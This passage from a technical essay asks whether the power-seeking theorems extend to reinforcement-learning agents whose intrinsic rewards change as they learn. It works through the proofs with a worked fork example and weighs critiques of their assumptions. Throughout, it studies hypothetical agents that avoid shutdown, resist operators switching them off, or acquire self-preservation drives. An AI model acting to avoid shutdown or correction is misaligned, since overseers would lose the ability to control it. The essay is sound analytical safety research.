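# Do power-seeking theorems apply to agents whose intrinsic rewards change as they learn?

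## Intrinsic rewards that change, and why the theorems might not cover them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its designers choose what earns reward, such as scoring points in a game or delivering a parcel. A small family of results, the power-seeking theorems, shows that under stated conditions, most of the fixed rewards designers could choose make it optimal for the agent to stay in operation and keep its options open. But many agents also receive intrinsic rewards, for encountering something new or for learning something. These rewards change as the agent gains experience, so a state that once earned a large reward may later earn none. It is not obvious that theorems about fixed rewards apply to such an agent.

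### Agents, rewards and bonuses

The usual model of an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) defines an MDP as having five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

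A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_i\Big].$$

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ = 0.9 and to 100 when γ = 0.99. So the closer γ is to 1, the more an agent loses if something ends its stream of rewards.

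The easiest task reward to write down is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else. It is also one of the hardest to learn from, because an agent that wanders at random may take a very long time to reach the goal even once, and it gets no signal until then. Designers therefore often add an exploration bonus, so that the agent maximises r + ξrᵉ, where r is the task reward, rᵉ the bonus and ξ a weight. Some agents maximise the bonus alone. The literature calls rᵉ the intrinsic reward and r the extrinsic reward, mostly to set r apart from the bonus, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) explains. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, counts a reward as intrinsic if it uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden facts about the environment.

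A novelty bonus must shrink as the novelty fades. Morere and Ramos point out that the agent then needs more data to learn, because the action values it is estimating keep changing. Its estimates also lag behind these changes, so they still include bonuses it has already used up, and the agent may oscillate between neighbouring states in pursuit of rewards that are no longer there.

### The main bonuses in one notation

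Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, write exploration bonuses in the general form B(s, a, s′ | φ). This is the reward the agent gets for moving from s to s′ by action a, where φ is the memory that determines the bonus, such as visit counts, beliefs or the weights of a neural network. If φ changes as the agent acts, the bonus for the same transition changes too. The formulas for the first three bonuses below come from their paper, and the other four are in standard form. N(s′) is the number of visits to s′, including the current one.

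- First-visit bonus: B = 1 if N(s′) = 1, and 0 otherwise. Here φ is the record of states visited, and one visit exhausts a state for good.
- Square-root count bonus: B = 1/√N(s′), usually times a constant. Each visit adds one to the count and lowers the next payment.
- State entropy: B = −log p_φ(s′), where p_φ is the agent's running estimate of how often it visits each state. The estimate shifts at every step, including steps the agent spends elsewhere.
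- Prediction error, in the version of Pathak and colleagues (2017): B = ½‖f_φ(ψ(s), a) − ψ(s′)‖². The network f_φ predicts the features ψ of the next observation, and training it on what the agent sees reduces the error.
- Random network distillation, from Burda and colleagues (2018): B = ‖g_φ(s′) − g*(s′)‖². The network g* has random weights that never change. A second network, g_φ, learns to copy its outputs, and copies them better on familiar states.
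- Information gain: B = D_KL(p(θ | φ, s, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | φ)), where θ stands for unknown facts about the environment and D_KL measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The bonus is the size of the change in belief, so it fades as beliefs settle.
- Learning progress, an idea of Jürgen Schmidhuber's that Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed further: B = E_φ − E_φ′, the agent's prediction error before an update of its model minus the error after it. The bonus depends on how fast the model is improving at that moment.

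In environments where no image repeats exactly, plain counts are useless, so designers use pseudo-counts, which also count visits to similar states. Like plain counts, pseudo-counts change as the agent visits more states.

The table gives what one state pays on each of its first five visits, beside a fixed task reward of 1.

| Reward | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
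| Fixed task reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-visit bonus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square-root count bonus | 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| State entropy | 2.40 | 1.79 | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Prediction error | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Learning progress | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The numbers are illustrative calculations, not experimental results. In the entropy row, the agent spends ten steps elsewhere and then five in a row in this state, and p_φ is the share of steps spent in this state. The last two rows use an invented learning curve in which prediction error starts at 1.0, falls as shown, and stays at 0.1 from the fifth visit on.

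Two of the rows behave in ways that the word "novelty" does not suggest. Learning progress rises before it falls, because a model may need some data before it begins to improve. The entropy bonus recovers when the agent spends time elsewhere. If the agent now spends 35 steps away and returns, the state's bonus is about 2.14, nearly double its last value, because the state's share of the agent's time has dropped. An argument that works for a bonus that only decreases may therefore fail for one that recovers.

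Noise also affects prediction error and learning progress differently. If a state shows the agent a new fair coin toss each time, no model can predict the result, so the error stays high while learning progress goes to zero. Belikov lists fixation on a noise source among the known failures of agents that pursue prediction error. People seem to be closer to agents that pursue learning progress. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), recent cognitive science suggests that the speed at which uncertainty falls motivates us more than the uncertainty itself.

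Some intrinsic rewards are defined in a way that doesn't change as the agent learns. Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence the states that follow, depends on the environment's dynamics and not on the agent's history. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) contrasts it on this point with rewards tied to the agent's past path. Formally, empowerment is the maximum, over ways of choosing the action, of the mutual information between the action and the next state, so each state has one value in a fixed environment. In practice, agents have to estimate it. Belikov derives the estimate log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s), where q is a learned guess at which action caused a transition and π is the current policy. Both q and π change during training, so the reward the agent receives can change even if the designer specified a fixed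 one.

In September 2026, Belikov proposed training networks of agents that each have their own intrinsic reward, and placing intrinsically motivated agents in worlds where every action uses energy. Below a critical energy level, an agent's movements would become noisy or some of its actions would stop working. An agent that maximises empowerment could then develop a drive to avoid running low and to return regularly to places where it can recharge. Belikov has not yet tested this prediction, but if it is correct, the agent would have a reason to look after itself that did not come from any task.

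The notation also fits a language model trained with reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). If the developer adds a reward bonus for answers unlike the model's earlier ones, φ is the record of those earlier answers.

### Where the theorems meet the bonuses

The best-known of the theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Curious agents were among the cases they had in mind. They motivate their approach partly by noting that someone may know the environment a system will operate in without knowing what it will be rewarded for, including, for instance, the exact form of its intrinsic motivation. There they cite Pathak and colleagues, whose bonus is the prediction error in the list above. They also mention curiosity as a case in which avoiding death in a video game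 is useful to the agent.

Their mathematics, however, has no place for φ. A reward function in their framework is a vector with one entry per state. To value a policy, they take the discounted number of visits that it makes to each state, multiply by that state's entry, and add up. This works only if the tenth visit to a state earns the same as the first, apart from the discount. Suppose an agent enters a state and stays there forever, with γ = 0.9. A fixed reward of 1 is worth 10 to it. The square-root count bonus is worth about 4.5, and the first-visit bonus exactly 1. One could of course choose an entry for the vector that reproduces any one of these totals, but the same entry would then give the wrong total for an agent that visits the state once and leaves. (These sums follow directly from the definitions; Turner and colleagues do not discuss the case.)

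The theorems' conclusion could still be true for curious agents, since the informal argument for it is broad. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) makes the familiar point that most goals are impossible to achieve once the agent has shut down. Finding new things would seem to be one of those goals. But an open option is valuable to an agent with a fixed reward because the agent might want to use it, perhaps many times. A curious agent that has already seen where every option leads may get very little value from keeping them open. These intuitions conflict, and a proof about fixed reward vectors does not settle which is right.

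### What "seeking power" may mean

Part of the difficulty is that "power-seeking" covers several behaviours that need not go together. An agent may avoid being shut down, keep its options open, or gather resources such as energy, money or computing power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that several of the theorems are about avoiding shutdown and preserving options, and don't directly show that agents pursue power, which is what people who worry about AI taking control from humanity need to show.

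An earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), which Thorstad also examines, does include resources. Its agent divides resources among regions of the universe, and will drain a region it doesn't care about if the resources would be more useful to it elsewhere. But the model assumes that what the agent values depends on resources. Turner points this out in a post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, and drops the assumption. In his framework with Smith and colleagues, a state gives an agent power to the extent that the agent could do well from there on average across many reward functions, which is much closer to having options than to owning things.

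The distinction matters in practice for a curious agent. Suppose such an agent is in a hall with twenty rooms, all of which it knows by heart, and a one-way door to a single room it has never seen. A first-visit bonus rewards it for going through the door. If it does, it stays in operation and keeps the same resources, but gives up nearly all its options. It has therefore not sought power if power is measured by resources, and has lost power if power is measured by options. Yet it would still resist being switched off on the way to the door, since it would lose the bonus. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises a related worry about agents in general, that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the available options, and a tendency to seek power then doesn't predict what the agent will choose.

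Suppose an agent acts in an MDP that contains a shutdown state, from which it can reach no other state. At step t the agent receives the reward B(s, a, s′ | φ_t), and the same transition updates φ_t to φ_{t+1}. Does a theorem that assumes each state has a fixed reward imply that this agent will avoid the shutdown state, or prefer actions that leave it more options? Anyone who answers yes must also specify what takes the place of the fixed reward, what collection of rewards "most" refers to, and whether the claim is about an optimal policy or the one that training produced.

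### Earlier work on curious agents and power

Nobody appears to have published a theorem extending the results of Turner and colleagues to intrinsic rewards that change as the agent learns, though the relevant work is scattered and one may exist. Two papers come close, using different approaches.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that power-seeking follows directly from curiosity and empowerment, and is not only a means to later reward. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, and a learning version of it called Self-AIXI. They show that one term in Self-AIXI's objective, which measures how far its predictions of its own actions are from the optimal policy, also appears in a formula for estimated empowerment. This term goes to zero as the agent learns, and they conclude that empowerment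 reaches its maximum. That conclusion does not seem to follow. When the term vanishes, the estimate of empowerment becomes accurate, but an accurate estimate can be low, and the agent need not move to states where empowerment is high. They also do not cover visit counts or learning progress. Empowerment is by definition control over future states, so an agent that maximises it seeks a sort of power, but this does not show that an agent rewarded for novelty does too.

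Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* is closer to the question. Its agents assign a utility to the whole history of actions and observations, so the framework already allows a reward that depends on past experience. One agent seeks knowledge, and its utility is higher the more possible environments its history has ruled out. Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by letting the environment overwrite their code, and ask which of them come to act only to survive.

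A reward-maximising agent that can tamper with its own inputs sets its reward signal to the maximum, and then its only concern is to stay intact. The knowledge-seeking agent "also tries to survive", because a broken agent cannot choose informative actions, but Ring and Orseau argue that its behaviour cannot be reduced to survival. They support this with a simpler, related agent that earns 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. This agent must stay intact to be surprised, but it must also look for surprises, because staying intact does not guarantee them.

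This is a reason to expect curious agents to value staying in operation as a means of learning, at least while there is something left to learn. It falls well short of a theorem like those Turner and colleagues prove. Ring and Orseau say that they mostly offer statements and arguments instead of theorems and proofs. They consider a few hand-picked utility functions, so they make no claim about what most changing rewards would favour. They also do not examine whether a knowledge-seeking agent keeps its options open.

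## What the power-seeking theorems assume and prove

The results usually called power-seeking theorems come from three papers, and their proofs share one idea. If an agent does best to shut down under one reward function, then swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of another state where the agent could remain usually gives a reward function under which it does best to stay on. When there are several states to swap with, each reward function that favours shutdown has several counterparts that favour staying on, so the counterparts must be more common. Most of the technical work is finding conditions under which the swap has this effect, and a reward that changes as the agent learns can violate those conditions.

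### The fork

Suppose an agent at a fork can either shut down permanently or enter room a, b or c. Once in a room, it can stay there or move to either of the other two, but it cannot return to the fork. The shutdown state and the three rooms have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, so there are 24 possible orders.

An agent that maximises its average reward per step goes to the place with reward 4 and stays there. That place is the shutdown state in 6 of the 24 orders, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or 75%. Any four distinct numbers give the same result, since only their order matters. Discounting doesn't change the result here either, because every place is one step from the fork.

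In this count, the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward at every step, just as it would in a room. Turner and colleagues treat terminal states this way. Shutdown is therefore not at a disadvantage merely because it is terminal, and the 75% comes entirely from there being three rooms and only one shutdown state.

### Visits and POWER

Turner and colleagues call the discounted visit counts that determine a policy's value its visit distribution. For an agent that starts in state s, this is

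$$f^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[e_{s_t}]$$

Here eₛ is the vector with a 1 for state s and 0 for every other state. With γ = 0.9, the vector f for the policy of shutting down at the fork has entries of 1 for the fork, 9 for the shutdown state and 0 for each room. The entries of f always add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in this case. The policy's value is fᵀr, where r is the vector of rewards.

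These vectors are the agent's options in the technical sense. An agent in the shutdown state has one, while an agent in a room has many. The theorems can ignore "dominated" options, which no reward function makes the only optimal plan. For example, alternating between rooms a and b is never strictly better than staying in whichever room gives more reward.

POWER, in capitals to mark the technical term, is the value an agent could get from a state, averaged over a distribution D of reward functions:

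$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

V* is the optimal value. The formula subtracts the reward of the state the agent is already in, because the agent has no control over that, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. Each room has 3/4, the average of the largest of three. The fork has 4/5, since from there the agent can still choose among all four places. So even entering a room costs the agent a little POWER, but shutting down costs it six times as much. (The figures for the fork follow from the definition; Turner and colleagues compute similar ones for a diagram of their own.)

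A patient agent can lose much POWER only by doing something it cannot undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. They prefer POWER to empowerment, partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead.

Their appendix also defines a version of POWER for agents that don't yet know how their world works, which is somewhat relevant to curious agents. In the example, an agent starts at a junction with two final states to the left and three to the right. Two of the states on the right can each be reached by only one action, hidden among an astronomical number of useless ones. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 1/2 at the junction. An agent that knows everything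 except the two hidden actions has 3/4, and one that knows everything has 5/6, so the agent can gain power by learning while it stays at the junction. An agent that is missing only the hidden actions has more power if it goes left, whereas a fully informed agent has more if it goes right.

### Orbits, and a result for every discount factor

POWER depends heavily on the distribution D. If D contains only one reward function, which pays 1 in the shutdown state and 0 elsewhere, then the shutdown state has the highest POWER possible. Turner and colleagues therefore don't rest their case on any one distribution. They take a reward function, or a distribution over reward functions, and consider its orbit: all the versions that result from permuting which state gets which reward. The 24 orders at the fork are an orbit, if one leaves the fork's own reward alone. (Permuting that too gives 120 orders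 and the same 75%.)

In the theorems, a statement holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make it true as make it false. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows an even split and doesn't count ties.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state, say entering and shutting down. The main condition is that the options left open by entering contain a copy of the options left open by shutting down. That is, some relabelling of states that swaps them in pairs must turn every visit distribution available after shutting down into one available after entering. Each of the two conclusions adds a condition of its own:

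- If shutting down cannot lead back to the present state, then entering leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond the two actions only by taking one of those actions now, then entering is optimal for most reward functions.

Both conclusions hold at every discount factor, but Turner and colleagues call the required symmetries hard to satisfy. The fork shows why if we compare entering room a with shutting down. The first conclusion applies, since swapping room a with the shutdown state provides the copy. The second doesn't, because the agent can reach room b either through room a or directly from the fork. The strict advantage it would imply doesn't exist here, since entering room a first is optimal in 6 of the 24 orders, the same number as shutting down.

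Now close two of the doors, so that the only way to rooms b and c is through room a. Both conditions hold, and Proposition 6.9 implies that entering is optimal in at least half the orders at any discount factor. How far above half depends on the agent's patience. With the rewards 1 to 4, entering is best in 12 of the 24 orders at γ = 0.1, in 14 at γ = 0.4 and in 18 at γ = 0.9. A very impatient agent hardly looks past room a, so it is really comparing one room with one shutdown state. (These counts are direct calculations from the definitions, not figures from the paper.)

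In the proof for this one-door fork, we take any reward vector r under which shutting down beats entering, and swap the rewards of room a and the shutdown state.

1. Under the new rewards, staying in room a is worth exactly what shutting down was worth before.
2. Shutting down was worth more than anything the agent could do by entering, and so more than staying in room a.
3. Under the new rewards, shutting down is worth exactly what staying in room a was worth before.
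4. So under the new rewards, entering beats shutting down.

A second swap restores the original vector, so one swap never turns two different vectors into the same vector. Therefore, at least as many reward vectors favour entering as favour shutting down.

Steps 1 and 3 are where the proof needs a fixed reward. They depend on an identity that runs through all of this work,

$$(P f)^\top (P r) = f^\top r,$$

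where P is the permutation. If the visits and the rewards move to new states together, the total stays the same. Swapping two numbers in r thus transfers an entire stream of payments from one state to another. A square-root count bonus has no such number to move, since every state follows the same schedule of payments.

### A broader result for average reward

The theorems require much less symmetry in the environment if the agent ranks policies by average reward per step. Only the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state then matters, because any reward it gets along the way is averaged over infinitely many steps. Turner and colleagues call these shares recurrent state distributions.

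Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run distributions, D and D′. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the remaining undominated long-run distributions share no states with either set. Then for most reward functions, an average-optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which the agent could stay for good. If the agent can reach another such state, it tends not to end up in the first. If it can reach at least three, the tendency is strict, meaning that the reverse statement fails. The fork has four such states, so the strict result applies to each of them, including the three doors.

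For an ordinary state, the corollary is about whether the agent stays there forever, not whether it passes through. An average-optimal robot tends not to stay in the middle of a particular room forever, but it may cross the middle many times. Shutdown is different because an agent that enters that state never leaves it. Turner and colleagues can therefore conclude, from a result about where agents end up, that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

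The theorems' best-known illustration is Pac-Man with the game's rules but without its score function. If going left means running into a ghost, the corollary implies that most reward functions make it average-optimal to go another way. The agent may still die later, though. In this model, a "game over" state shows the final configuration of the maze, so there are many such states, and the agent may avoid dying now in order to reach one with a higher reward.

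An action can also lead to more POWER without being more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which, under random rewards and with γ close to 1, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, but going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. POWER is a mean, so a few reward functions that gain a lot can raise it even if the powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. This can't happen when two actions lead to separate sets of final destinations and one set contains a copy of the other. The larger set then tends both to have more POWER and to be optimal.

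The proof needs a fixed reward at the same step as before, with the long-run shares in place of the discounted visits. The reward must also keep arriving in the long run to distinguish one policy from another. A first-visit bonus in a finite world averages zero under every policy, so every policy is optimal by this standard, including the one that shuts down immediately.

### Retargetability

The theorems so far assume that the agent acts optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that assumption. It starts from any procedure that takes a parameter θ and produces a decision. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome from the set A, and define f(B | θ) in the same way for the set B. At the fork, A contains only shutdown and B contains the three rooms.

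The procedure is retargetable from A to B by n permutations if three things hold for every θ in an orbit that makes A more likely than B:

- each of the n permutations turns θ into a parameter that makes B more likely than A;
- each result is still within the set of parameters under consideration;
- different permutations never produce the same result, even from different starting points.

By Theorem 3.6, the parameters that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1 in every orbit. This is because each parameter that favours A has n counterparts that favour B, and no two parameters share a counterpart.

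At the fork, each of the three permutations swaps shutdown with a different room. The table follows one of the six orders in which shutdown is best.

| | Shutdown | Room a | Room b | Room c | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| After swapping shutdown with a | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Room a |
| After swapping shutdown with b | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Room b |
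| After swapping shutdown with c | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Room c |

Each of the other five orders also gives three counterparts. All 18 are different, because you can tell which swap took place from the room that now holds the 4, and undoing that swap gives back the original. So n is 3, and at least n/(n+1) = 3/4 of each orbit makes a room at least as good as shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same three-quarters bound for a small diagram from the earlier paper that also has one shutdown state and three other places to stay. Their result settled whether more symmetries mean a stronger tendency, which the earlier paper had left open. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal to die immediately.

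Many decision rules besides optimal choice meet the three conditions. Turner and Tadepalli show this for agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and agents that minimise their utility. They illustrate it with three Pac-Man outcomes, a ghost (death), a cherry and an apple, which are assigned the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in all six possible orders. Both the maximiser and the minimiser survive in four of the six. A satisficer, which chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3, is more likely to survive than to die in two of the six and equally likely to do either in the other four. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because it is never more likely to die than to survive.

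The parameter doesn't have to be a reward. In another of their examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1 and lives otherwise. That procedure is also retargetable. An agent that ignores its parameter and picks an outcome at random is retargetable too, because whatever the parameter is, it picks an outcome in which it survives more often than not. These cases make the theorem very general, but they also suggest that it isn't quite about seeking anything, since an agent that chooses at random at the fork ends up in a room 75% of the time without preferring to be there.

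The conclusion depends heavily on what the permutations rearrange. Suppose the fork has three off switches and a single door to the rooms, and the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent then shuts down under 18 of the 24 permutations of four rewards over the four actions. Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions, as opposed to final outcomes, among the cases where their results are less worrying.

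The counting proof does not involve rewards, but showing that a particular procedure is retargetable does. The paper's general sufficient condition is that decisions depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, and its proof uses the same identity as before, with a fixed utility vector in place of r. (An outcome can be a single state or a whole trajectory, so the vector need not have one entry per state.) For a curious agent, one could look for another parameter, such as weights that determine which kinds of surprise count most. But one would then have to prove that permuting those weights redirects the agent from shutdown to something else, and the theorem does not show this.

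Turner and Tadepalli note that permuting a vector of zeros leaves it unchanged. No procedure can therefore retarget it, and the conditions fail if the agent favours A when all rewards are zero. The same is true of any vector whose entries are all equal. A first-visit bonus becomes a vector of zeros once the agent has seen everything.

### Goals that are compatible with training

One objection is that developers don't pick reward functions at random from an orbit, and that training is supposed to give the agent a suitable goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply Theorem 3.6 to the goals that remain possible after training. They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward vector under which the agent's trained behaviour in the visited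 states is optimal.

Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's learned behavior is compatible with wanting the coin or wanting to reach the end. Only a new level with the coin somewhere else can distinguish the two, and in such a level the agent ignores the coin and runs to the end.

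In the shutdown setting, the agent enters a new state where one action leads to a terminal state and the others do not. Krakovna and Kramar assume that from there it cannot return to any state it saw in training. Training then does not constrain the reward vector's entries for the new states, so permuting them gives another training-compatible goal. This meets the second of the three conditions for retargetability. To meet the first, they swap the reward of the terminal state with that of a state the agent can reach and then revisit forever.

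The agent receives the terminal state's reward only once. Let r(term) be that reward, r(rec) the reward of the state that the agent can revisit, and V the expected discounted number of visits to the revisitable state, counted from the next step. The argument assumes that V is greater than 1 and that no reward is negative.

1. If shutting down is optimal, then r(term) ≥ r(rec) · V, so the terminal state has the higher reward of the two.
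2. After the swap, the agent can collect the larger reward V times by staying on, or the smaller one once by shutting down.
3. So shutting down is no longer optimal.

If n states can serve as r(rec), then at least n/(n+1) of the goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The number n depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose a state lies on a ten-step loop and the agent first reaches it on its sixth step. At γ = 0.9, V is about 0.91 and the state doesn't count towards n, but at γ = 0.95, V is about 1.93 and it does. As γ approaches 1, every state that the agent can reach and revisit counts towards n.

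At the fork, all three rooms qualify at any positive discount factor, because the agent can enter a room immediately and stay. The guaranteed share is again 75%, but the true share may be higher because shutdown gives its reward only once in this model. With rewards of 1 to 4 and γ = 0.9, shutting down is worth at most 3.6, while staying in a room with reward 3 is worth 27, so the agent avoids shutdown in all 24 orders. With rewards of 100, 3, 2 and 1, shutting down is best in 6 of the 24 orders, so the true share is exactly 75%.

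The assumption that no reward is negative matters more than it seems to. If the rewards are changed to −1, −2, −3 and −4, shutting down gives the agent a return of −3.6 at worst, while the best room gives −9, so the agent shuts down in all 24 orders. These numbers are illustrative; Krakovna and Kramar list the assumption but don't work through a case in which it fails. In the framework of Turner and colleagues, subtracting 5 from every reward would not change the agent's choices, because the agent keeps receiving rewards in the terminal state too.

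The proof requires the reward r(rec) in the product r(rec) · V to be fixed, so that each visit to the state earns the same reward before discounting. A bonus that shrinks with each visit violates this requirement.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal has the form of a reward function, and that training picks it uniformly from the compatible set. The last assumption can't be literally true, because any positive multiple of a compatible reward vector is also compatible, and there is no uniform distribution over such an unbounded set. The argument needs only the weaker assumption that the permutations of a given vector are equally likely. This is still a substantial claim about how training works, and they list it among the assumptions they would like others to examine.

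### The premises side by side

| Premise | Turner and colleagues | Turner and Tadepalli | Krakovna and Kramar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the world | Finite states and actions | Finitely many items to permute; the world itself may be infinite | Finite states and actions |
| What the permutations act on | A fixed reward for each state | Any parameter of the decision procedure | A fixed reward for each state |
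| Do permuted versions stay in the allowed set? | Always, since every reward vector is in it | Must be shown case by case | Yes, for states the agent neither saw in training nor can leave for ones it did |
| Optimality | Optimal at any discount factor (6.9), or by average reward (6.13, 6.14) | Not required | Optimal for the learned goal, with a high enough discount factor |
| Sign of the rewards | Any | Any | None may be negative |
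| Origin of the goal | No assumption; the result is a count | No assumption; the result is a count | A random draw from the training-compatible goals |
| Where the proof uses a fixed reward | Value equals visits times a reward vector | Only in showing that a reward-based rule is retargetable | Every return to a state pays the same |

Readers can check a curious agent against a theorem's assumptions by going down that theorem's column. For example, visit counts and squared prediction errors meet the requirement that rewards be nonnegative, but learning progress can violate it because an update sometimes makes a model's predictions worse.

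The theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that fails them may still avoid shutdown. Fairly small imperfections violate them. Suppose that on one step in a hundred, something bumps the robot at the fork into a neighbouring room, and it walks straight back. In the long run, it splits its time about 99 to 1 between two rooms. Shutdown puts 100% of its time in one state, and no relabelling of states turns that into a 99-to-1 split, so Corollary 6.14 no longer applies. Yet the robot still avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 orders, because staying in a room with a reward of 4 still gives it an average reward of at least 3.97. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their similarity condition hard to meet, and leave "almost similar" sets to future work.

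### What a count of reward functions can show

Even if 18 of 24 permutations favour staying on, a real system does not necessarily have a 75% chance of resisting shutdown, because designers do not choose among the 24 at random. A designer who wants the agent to shut down will try to assign the reward of 4 to shutdown, and may well succeed.

Turner and colleagues concede the point in a footnote, where they remark that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. In their discussion they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that this may be hard to do, so many of the functions designers write down could still encourage harmful power-seeking. This worry seems reasonable, but it is about designers, and the theorem doesn't support it. The count becomes a probability only for someone who treats all the states alike, for instance by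 regarding each state's reward as an independent draw from the same distribution. For such a person, shutdown has a 1 in 4 chance of being the best choice at the fork, but few people know so little about a system they have built.

Krakovna and Kramar answer part of this objection, since they count only goals compatible with training. Their result is a good reply to the claim that correct behaviour in training rules out resistance to shutdown. But they still have to assume that whatever training leaves undecided is drawn at random. If training tends to favour some compatible goals over others, the share of systems that avoid shutdown could be almost anything.

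The objection is slightly different for a curious agent, because its designer knows the formula for the bonus and hasn't drawn it from an orbit. One could still ask what most permutations of the bonus would favour, but a permuted bonus might be one no designer would use, such as a novelty bonus that rewards the agent for visiting one room according to how novel another room is.

The count also depends on how finely the model divides up the world. If the agent could choose among three final configurations when shutting down, and the reward function could assign them different rewards, there would be three ways to be off and three rooms to be on in. The share that avoids shutdown would drop from 75% to 50%, although the agent and its surroundings would be much the same. A defender of the theorems can answer that the real world has far more ways of being on than off, however one divides it.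 That is plausible for most machines, but it is an empirical claim that somebody has to check for the system in question.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* raises the worry that power cannot rank some options, and the theorems have a similar limit. They compare two sets of options only if one contains a copy of the other, and there may easily be cases where neither does. POWER assigns every state a number, but the resulting ranking can change with the distribution of reward functions, which is why Turner and colleagues turned to orbits.

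Thorstad also argues that a means can be useful for a goal without an agent pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. In the fork example, the agent walks into a room and stays there in 18 of the 24 orders. It takes nothing from anyone and would have no reason to keep acquiring rooms beyond those it needed. To conclude that an agent would fight its operators, one must also assume that the operators can reach the off switch, that the agent can stop them, and that the reward for staying on outweighs any reward lost by stopping them.

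Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their theorems to suggest that average-optimal agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others in the environment, but they say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER takes it away from anyone else.

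## Deciding which reward the agent optimises, and testing a frozen bonus

Before applying any of these theorems to a curious agent, we have to decide what the agent is maximising. This is clear when the reward is fixed. But when the bonus depends on a memory φ that changes at every step, the value of a plan depends on which version of φ is used to score it, and shutting down can be optimal under one version but not another.

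### Three readings of "optimising a moving reward"

A frozen-bonus planner uses the bonus as it stands now. At step t it looks for the plan with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, B(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}, s_{t+i+1} \mid \phi_t)\Big],$$

takes the first action, updates its memory to φ_{t+1} and plans again. A foreseeing planner maximises the same sum with φ_{t+i} in place of φ_t, so its plan allows for the bonus falling as the agent learns. The remaining possibility is to credit the agent with no plan at all. One then treats the whole training process as a decision procedure that turns a parameter into a policy, and asks which policies it tends to produce.

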